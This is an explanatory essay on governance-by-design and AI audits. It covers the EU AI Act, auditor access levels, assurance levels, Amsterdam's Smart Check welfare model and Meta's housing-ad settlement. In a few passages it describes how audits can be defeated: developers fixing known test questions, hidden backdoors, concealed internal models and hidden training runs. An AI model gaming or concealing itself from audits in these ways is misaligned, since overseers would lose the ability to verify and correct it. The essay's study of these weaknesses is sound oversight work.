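# Governance-by-design and independent AI assurance: what they mean in practice and whether audits can verify AI systems

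## What governance-by-design, assurance and audits are

Governance-by-design means building rules, records and points of human control into a technical system during development, instead of relying on supervision afterwards. Independent assurance means that someone other than the maker gathers and judges evidence about the system, or about the organisation behind it, so that others have good grounds to rely on the maker's claims. Artificial intelligence has brought the two together. Employers, banks and public agencies use AI to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit, and the people affected can rarely inspect the software. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to write outside audits into law. Whether such an audit can establish that an AI system is safe or fair depends largely on what the auditor gets to see and the standard the auditor applies.

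### Rules built into technology

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, of the University of California, Berkeley, defined governance-by-design in *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018) as "the purposeful effort to use technology to embed values". The practice is older than modern AI. Copy protection on a film embeds the copyright holder's interests, and encryption on a phone embeds privacy, even against police with a warrant. In both cases, engineers use design to settle a question that a parliament or a court might have settled.

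Mulligan and Bamberger thought that governance-by-design was being used too often and too carelessly, and they identified four recurring dysfunctions from four case studies. First, technical fixes overreach. Copy protection stops a pirate, but it also stops a teacher whom the law allows to show a clip, because code cannot weigh circumstances as a judge would. Second, fixes tend to serve one or a few values at the expense of others, especially broad human rights. Third, agencies, legislatures and courts often lack technical expertise, and their procedures are poorly suited to regulating through design. Fourth, people in private venues make political choices that affect the whole public, and those choices then look like facts about the technology.

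Their remedy was four rules: design with restraint so that later change stays possible, put human and public rights first, give regulators broad authority and real expertise, and keep policymaking public. Four case studies cannot show how common the dysfunctions are, but the mechanism applies fairly easily to AI. An engineer who tunes a hiring tool until men and women pass at equal rates has chosen one of several meanings of fairness, and rejected applicants see the result but not that choice.

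### What it means for an AI system

The European Union's AI Act turns governance-by-design into legal duties for makers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Three of the Act's articles describe controls that engineers have to build.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers documented risk assessment. The maker must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add any that emerge after the sale. It must then address the risks in a fixed order, first removing or reducing them through design as far as technically feasible, then adding controls for what remains, and then informing and, where necessary, training the organisations that will use the system. Testing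 must take place before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds that the maker has already defined.

That last requirement helps auditors, since nobody can quietly move a written threshold to fit a disappointing result. But the article itself sets no thresholds. It requires only that they suit the system's purpose and that the remaining risk be "judged" acceptable, without specifying by whom. If the maker decides alone, this is very close to the public choice made in private that Mulligan and Bamberger warned about.

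*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the maker after the sale and by the organisation that uses the system. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

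*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires the maker to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar means. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. With remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Because the log must identify the people who confirmed the match, an inspector can later find out whether the second check took place.

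None of the three articles binds anyone yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The date for AI inside products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to allow technical standards to be ready before the duties apply. Those standards are supposed to translate the legal wording into concrete procedures. Until they exist, auditors have few concrete criteria for checking compliance with Article 9.

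AI agents are systems that carry out actions such as running code or editing records. For engineers who build them, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, a paper from August 2026, recommends narrow permissions, "boring" logs, a staging area where risky changes wait before they take effect, and changes that staff can undo. The paper argues that a modest model that works only in a staging queue and has to ask for review may be safer than a stronger model with thin logs and direct access to the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on shared computers. Systems with more authority need more of these controls, and a harmless drafting assistant needs few. Companies that train large models can add a release gate, a point before launch when someone with the power to hold the model back must confirm that it has passed its tests.

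### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Testers run it on ten thousand old cases and find that it ranks 4 per cent of the true emergencies too low. This is an evaluation, which measures what the system does but does not judge whether the result is acceptable. An audit also needs criteria, which can be a written standard, threshold or promise. If the company had promised at most 3 per cent, an auditor could check how the testers chose the cases, compare the result with the promise, and report that the company fell short.

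Assurance means gathering and judging evidence so that others can rely on a claim, and an audit is one way to provide that assurance. Certification is a formal statement by an assessment body that an organisation or product conforms to a standard. Our imaginary company might well hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, even if no one had counted the misranked patients.

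Who does the checking also matters. If the company tests its own program, that is a first-party assessment, and if the hospital tests it before buying, that is a second-party assessment. A third party is neither maker nor customer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes the maker's own audit department, though the paper's argument is plainly about people outside the company. Even a genuine third party may depend on the maker for its fee and its access.

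Kim and colleagues also distinguish sharply between audit and assurance, drawing on business accounting. They say that in accounting, an audit checks whether a firm's statements and records are accurate, while assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. Applied to AI, audits mostly take place after deployment, examine outcomes and look for fault. Assurance also examines how the makers arrived at those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and involves working with the makers to fix problems. The team developed an assurance method that includes interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and on a tool that allocates housing assistance in a public agency, and they interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that people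 can use the method and that it finds problems particular to a system, but it shows little more than that because there were only two pilots and the method's designers ran both.

Other writers do not follow this distinction. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic examination of "an organization's activities, records, technologies, and claims", which includes the processes that Kim and colleagues reserve for assurance. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but the contrast between finding faults and helping to fix them has some substance, because an assessor who has helped developers fix a system has a stake in finding that the fix worked.

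### What the assessor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an auditor might have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and look at its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model. The auditor can inspect its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and can also fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about the model and its development, such as source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. White-box access does not include this information, and an auditor cannot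 tell from the weights alone how the developer chose the training data.

They argue against relying on black-box access because a modern AI system accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction and must guess which ones are worth trying. Testers miss failures that their guesses don't cover, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Black-box testers also cannot examine the system's parts separately. When it refuses a dangerous request, they cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it refused, so they don't know what would happen if the filter failed. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, or fine-tune it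 to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability.

Developers have objected. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Security is the more serious worry, because weights are valuable and a company cannot take back a leaked copy. In response, they propose "de facto white-box access", which lets auditors run any procedure on the model through an interface without being able to copy the weights. This seems a fair reply on theft, but it does not address the cost. Their table of techniques shows what each kind of access makes possible, but not whether auditors with more access find more faults in practice. Testing that would take experiments with planted faults.

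### How sure the assessor can be

Accountants have long distinguished between limited and reasonable assurance. In a limited-assurance engagement, the accountant mainly asks questions and checks whether the figures look plausible, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest that they are wrong. In a reasonable-assurance engagement, which includes the ordinary audit of a company's accounts, the accountant tests records and controls and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, but not certainty. The public often mistakes it for a guarantee against fraud, a misunderstanding that auditors call the expectations gap.

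Brundage and colleagues extend this scale to developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long an audit takes, what access it needs and what it can miss. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Rough cost |
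|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, with written-out reasoning and output probabilities; safety filters on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, some key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; all safeguards removable | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
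| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs throughout and checks on the hardware | Several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company states at face value. In the sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This wording closely matches an accountant's limited assurance. Such an audit can catch an obvious dangerous ability or an obvious gap in the paperwork, but it will miss deliberate concealment and abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out. Under some professional standards,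 it would not count as an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. These checks are enough to expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a hidden training run. AAL-3 should catch most concealment unless someone has corrupted the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is meant to withstand active cheating by a company or a state. The idea for this level comes from arms-control treaty verification, because the auditing literature has no settled notion of "very high" assurance.

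Brundage and colleagues return throughout the scheme to a mistake they call abstraction error, in which an auditor's conclusion is correct for one part but wrong for the whole. The auditor might examine the flagship product while the company runs a riskier version internally, or the company might add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit. Components that are safe individually might be unsafe in combination. The public interface might be well guarded but the model's weights poorly guarded, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards. The scheme's lower levels leave most of these possibilities open, so they support claims about a system much better than claims about a company.

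In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year, given investment. They thought AAL-3 would possibly follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced frontier AI companies. The levels grade an audit's time, access and methods, but nobody has yet shown how often an audit at a given level reaches the right answer. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would presumably do more of that work under the scheme.

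### Where the two halves meet

Deep access does little to help an auditor if the system kept no usable records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a June 2026 paper, distinguishes audit records from ordinary logs, including those merely labeled "compliance". Ordinary logs help developers diagnose failures. The programmer decides what goes in them, and nobody guarantees that they are complete. An audit record has to show an outsider, perhaps years later, what the system did and on whose authority. It therefore needs a fixed structure, a design that captures every relevant event without leaving the choice to the programmer, and protection that makes tampering visible.

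*Soei* (2026), a design for AI agents that write software, uses a hash chain to make tampering with its log visible. Each entry carries a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from there on. The chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged, so completeness needs a separate guarantee. The paper also states that governance evidence "has to exist at the time of the action"; an auditor cannot recover an approval that nobody recorded, whatever access they have.

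In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose an equivalent of aviation's flight recorder for highly automated systems. Their independent audit would combine this record with a risk assessment before launch and a check on adherence to local rules. They add that a recorder alone does not explain a crash, since investigators also need witnesses and forensic evidence. Their plan to turn laws and good practice into pass-or-fail rules is less convincing, because such rules can establish whether a system keeps a log but work poorly for judging whether the operator can really overrule it.

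The usual logs would not be enough to answer that second question anyway. They record inputs, outputs, times, errors and model versions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from causes outside these records, such as unclear roles, careless delegation and oversight that nobody exercised. A log might show a recommendation at 10:02 and an official's approval at 10:03 without showing whether the official read the file.

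*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people judged pretrial cases from the file, sometimes with a computed risk score and sometimes without. Those who saw the score decided no more accurately, and under some conditions their decisions showed a wider racial gap, because people anchored on the number. The experiment did not take place in a courtroom, but it shows how a human can formally make the final decision while the system's pattern still shapes the outcome. An auditor who confirms that an override button exists has checked only the design, so someone also has to find out whether people press it when the output is wrong.

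Even guarantees "by construction" need this kind of check. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book by an IBM engineer, describes a design in which every action that passes a checkpoint carries a verified authorisation. The guarantee assumes that every route to action has a correctly working checkpoint and that nobody has compromised the keys. Goujon states these assumptions openly and reports no measurements. An outsider would have to test whether a real installation satisfies them. Brundage and colleagues give a small example of such a test at AAL-2, where the auditor uses the company's decision records to confirm that it followed its release gate for a particular launch. This test is possible only if the company has a release gate and keeps records of its decisions.

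How much any such check is worth comes down to five questions:

1. What claim did the assessor check? A finding about one model may not hold for the product around it, let alone for the company.
2. Against what criteria? It helps to know who wrote them, and whether they did so before seeing the results.
3. On what evidence? The company's own statements, outputs from a black box and a look at the weights support very different conclusions.
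4. Who chose and paid the assessor? A company that can pick its own examiner can also pick a lenient one.
5. What followed from a bad result? It could be a repair, a fine, a cancelled launch, or nothing.

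## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, designed to be fair from the start

Smart Check was a computer model that the city of Amsterdam built to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Design work began in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. National officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's officials knew this history and wanted to do better. The fullest account of their attempt is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has examined welfare algorithms in five European countries.

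Until then, a caseworker read each application and referred suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, and their work can delay payments. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find something wrong in a larger share of cases. One internal document projected that it would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. People who receive too much have to pay it back, which can leave them in debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's purpose as preventing these debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

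### The safeguards

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it as open-source software in *InterpretML*. The model has a separate curve for each input. One curve might show how many points an applicant gains or loses for each address on file, and another might do the same for savings. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

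*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how training produces the curves. It starts with a shallow decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no splits, that uses only the first input. A second tree uses only the second input to predict the error left by the first. The procedure cycles through all the inputs many times, and the software then merges the trees for each input into one curve. Because the score is a sum, staff can see exactly what each fact about an applicant contributed. The simple structure stops the model from learning complicated combinations of inputs, though Nori and colleagues say it can still be as accurate as many opaque models.

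However, a readable curve doesn't show which people sit at each end of it. If migrants tend to have more addresses on file, a model can penalize them without using their nationality. Amsterdam's team knew this and limited the model to 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

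According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, made the final decision on the benefit. Staff received training against automation bias. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

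The model's weak point was its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the "investigation-worthy" label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. Cases with the label were also overrepresented. They made up more than half the training data, whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with.

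### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

To test for bias, the city first had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the investigation, applies four common measures to the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
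| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share needed no investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The percentages also imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation according to the city's labels, compared with about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants. This difference in rates makes it hard to satisfy all the measures at once.

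A hypothetical example shows why. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with serious errors in 200 of group A's applications and 100 of group B's. A model catches 80 per cent of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones, which seems fair. In group A it flags 160 faulty applications and 80 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. In group B it flags 80 faulty applications and 90 sound ones, so just over half of its flags are wrong.

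To make flags equally accurate in both groups while still catching 80 faulty applications in group B, the model can wrongly flag only 40 people there, or 4.4 per cent of those with sound applications. An applicant with a sound application in group A is then more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. Alternatively, the model could keep both wrongful-flagging rates at 10 per cent and make flags about equally accurate by catching only 71 of the 200 faulty applications in group A.

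When two groups' underlying rates differ and the model is imperfect, its predictions cannot be equally reliable for both groups while its false positive and false negative rates are also equal. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states this result for yes-or-no predictions, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a version of it for risk scores. Better engineering won't remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect, so somebody has to choose which of these measures to equalize.

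Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials reasoned that an investigation without cause does real harm and that every group should carry the same burden of it. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. Their choice is defensible, but so is choosing the false discovery rate, since flags that are wrong at different rates for Dutch and foreign applicants could also count as unequal treatment. Philosophers disagree about this too, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using the false positive rate, which is closely related to the city's measure, to judge fairness at all.

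### Reweighting the past

The city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

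The team also measured the caseworkers' bias in the same way, which is less common. That bias ran in the opposite direction, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training but leaves the model's inputs the same. The textbook method calculates how many cases of each kind there would be if nationality and the label were unrelated, then divides that by the actual number. Suppose the records cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 50 investigation-worthy cases. Each such Western case therefore counts as 50/40, or 1.25 cases, and each such non-Western case as 50/60, or 0.83. For the remaining cases, the weights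 are reversed, at 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. In the weighted records, the two groups are equally likely to be labeled investigation-worthy, so using an input as a stand-in for nationality helps the model less during training.

After Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, the measure the city had chosen to equalise. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially, and so had the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and everyone else. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often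 before the change, but the city had never tested for bias against parents.

The proofs rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. In Amsterdam, one particular correction improved results on the measure the city was watching and worsened them on others.

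### The pilot

In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or into August according to other accounts. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also treated these groups worse. The model didn't deliver the promised efficiency either. Investigations increased, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers.

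Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. A model trained on records in which most cases were worth investigating will overestimate how many new cases are, and a higher threshold would probably have fixed that. Lighthouse's analysts have no comparable explanation for why the bias reversed.

Openresearch.amsterdam, a municipal research site, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on performance, and both rest on a shaky comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare it only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period. According to the Pulitzer Center text, however,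 a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

The two accounts of bias may be closer than they look, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 of 800. An unbiased model would produce a gap that large by chance roughly 15 per cent of the time. If twice as many men and women were wrongly flagged, the chance would be less than 5 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to read the pilot as showing a real bias against women, and it might also be reasonable to call it "inconclusive".

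The alderman responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that it had met its condition of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot could provide that certainty, since a sample can show that a gap between groups is probably small but not that it is zero. If the city had written down a maximum tolerated gap beforehand, along with the number of applications needed to detect it, the pilot would have had a test it could pass or fail. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. The council agreed with the alderman in April 2024.

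### How outsiders checked the figures

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector AI are still relatively rare, and Amsterdam's openness made this one possible. Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents under public-records law in January 2023, and the city handed them over at once. The journalists, whom the city had not selected, received several versions of the model itself, which is more than many professional auditors get.

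But European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, which were needed to check how the model had treated real people. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data, and the officials sent back only totals. These covered eight demographic splits, each for the training data, the first test and the pilot, and for the model before and after reweighting.

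This worked well enough to confirm the bias in the first version and to uncover the effect on parents. It also meant trusting the organisation under examination, which could have made the numbers up, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that. In practice, reproducing the results was more of a problem. The city had documented nearly everything, but it had not kept the records it needed to fully repeat its most important test. Officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall picture was the same.

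Totals for one characteristic at a time also cannot show whether the model is unfair to people with a particular combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that reweighting might remove the bias against migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### Whether the design failed

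Lighthouse Reports regards Smart Check as a failure, and given the project's own aims, it's hard to disagree. The city wanted a model that was fairer and more effective than its caseworkers. After years of work and roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, it could not show that the model was either. Meanwhile, the city had told the public in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. The city based both statements on test results that the pilot did not confirm.

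Yet the safeguards did catch the problem. The first test exposed a bias that would otherwise have reached applicants, the pilot exposed another, and an official with the power to stop the project did so within months. In the childcare scandal, by contrast, wrongful accusations continued for six years. On this reading, the pilot served its purpose, but the approvals did very little. Deloitte and the two data-protection bodies had approved the model before anyone knew how it would behave on live applications. The outcome changed because an official acted on measurements of the model's behaviour.

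After stopping the model, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose judgements, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this part of the decision difficult. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. One answer is that a model applies the same mistake to every application in the city, while caseworkers' mistakes vary. That is a reason for caution with models, but hardly a reason to ignore the caseworkers' bias.

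### The people who wanted no version of it

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed the project long before the pilot. It first saw the plan in the autumn of 2021 and, after two more meetings, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Its members objected that treating traits such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was using personal data on this scale without transparency or democratic control, and that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. They also wrote that the whole method was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

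When fraud is rare, a model can flag more people who haven't committed fraud than people who have. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would flag 24 fraudsters and 97 other people. The city could fairly answer that Smart Check was meant to detect errors of all kinds, which are more common than fraud, and that caseworkers were already flagging people on weak grounds. It argued in the Algorithm Register that a more accurate model would reduce needless investigations and so improve proportionality.

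In response to the council, the team continued the project but reduced the number of variables in the model, removed age and took more care to demonstrate responsible use of personal data. De Koning doubted that the full council would ever have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that they had distrusted the project from the start, partly because of the risk that the computer system would discriminate. She did not defend the caseworkers either, as the council had always called their process discriminatory.

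So the council could improve the model but not prevent it. Openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation "played a crucial role", which is true for the list of variables. Elected politicians had even less influence. The city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. Mulligan and Bamberger listed much the same problem, public choices made in private, among the dysfunctions of governance-by-design. For a later project on recognising objects in camera images, the city set up a panel of residents that takes part throughout research and development, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*.

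Some evidence suggests that officials cannot simply guess what benefit recipients would accept. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between a slow decision by a human and a faster one by AI with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than others did. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. The choices were imaginary and none of the respondents were from Amsterdam, but the finding supports consulting the people affected early.

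No bias test could answer the council's main objection. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes a similar point about an American tool that predicts reoffending. Even if its error rates had been the same for Black and white defendants, people could still ask whether a court should detain someone for a crime that a model predicts. He and his co-authors on an earlier book treat fairness measures as diagnostics that may reveal a problem in the wider system, never as targets to satisfy. De Zwart said Amsterdam had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea.

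The Netherlands has not settled whether governments should use profiling algorithms. In June 2026 the standards body NEN published what TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) presents as a practical guide to help public bodies judge whether such an algorithm is fair. The same month, Amnesty International demanded a ban on risk profiling by governments and an immediate halt until the ban takes effect (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Amsterdam has given up using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. It also promised a report on the biases of its human caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

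## Meta's housing ads and the reviewer who checked their fairness

Unlike Amsterdam, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to write down how large a gap between groups it would tolerate. In June 2022 it settled a discrimination suit brought by the US government. It agreed to change how it delivers housing ads, meet numerical fairness targets, and let an outside reviewer check the figures every four months.

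According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the case began in August 2018, when a senior federal housing official filed a complaint about Meta's ads. The Justice Department later sued under the Fair Housing Act, which bars discrimination in housing sales, rentals and advertising based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes it as the government's first suit over algorithmic bias under that law. The government alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits, and that it used such traits to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on these traits to select which users in an advertiser's chosen audience would see the ad.

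Meta denied wrongdoing. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, it stopped using its look-alike tool for housing ads and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options related to protected traits. It also paid $115,054, the most the law then allowed and a trivial sum for Meta. Ad delivery was harder to fix because Meta had no single option to switch off.

### How a neutral advertiser gets a skewed audience

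When there is space for an ad on someone's screen, Meta's software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. It multiplies each ad's bid by the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, then adds a score for the ad's quality, and the ad with the highest total wins. Suppose a landlord asks to reach every adult in a city, and the software predicts that 3 in 100 women will click but only 2 in 100 men. Leaving quality aside, the ad's total is 50% higher when the viewer is a woman. It therefore wins more of those auctions, and its audience skews towards women although the landlord never asked for that.

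Meta's technical paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that people's clicks can reflect historical injustice and that a system trained on them may carry it forward. After a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups, Meta gave housing advertisers a look-alike tool that ignored age, gender and postcode. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that other academics tested this tool from outside Meta and found that demographic bias persisted. Amsterdam had a similar result when it left nationality out of its model. The 2022 settlement therefore addressed who sees an ad as well as the system's inputs.

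### The Variance Reduction System

Meta's system works in rounds while an ad is running. It starts from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person in proportion to the number of ads they saw.

The ad then runs without interference for a fixed number of impressions. An impression is a single display of the ad, so one user can generate several. Meta's software counts how many impressions went to each group. It uses the sex that users list in their profiles. Meta has no data on users' race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live.

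Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white, 30 per cent are Black and 10 per cent are from other groups. On the name alone, the best guess is that a user with that surname is white. But suppose the user lives in a postal area that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 people from each other group. The method multiplies the surname shares by these rates, which gives 60 for white, 120 for Black and 10 for other groups. The total is 190, so the chance that the user is Black is 120 out of 190, or 63 per cent. That is above Meta's 50 per cent threshold for assigning someone to a group.

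Next, the software adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy. Without the noise, someone could compare two counts that differ by one person and work out that person's likely race.

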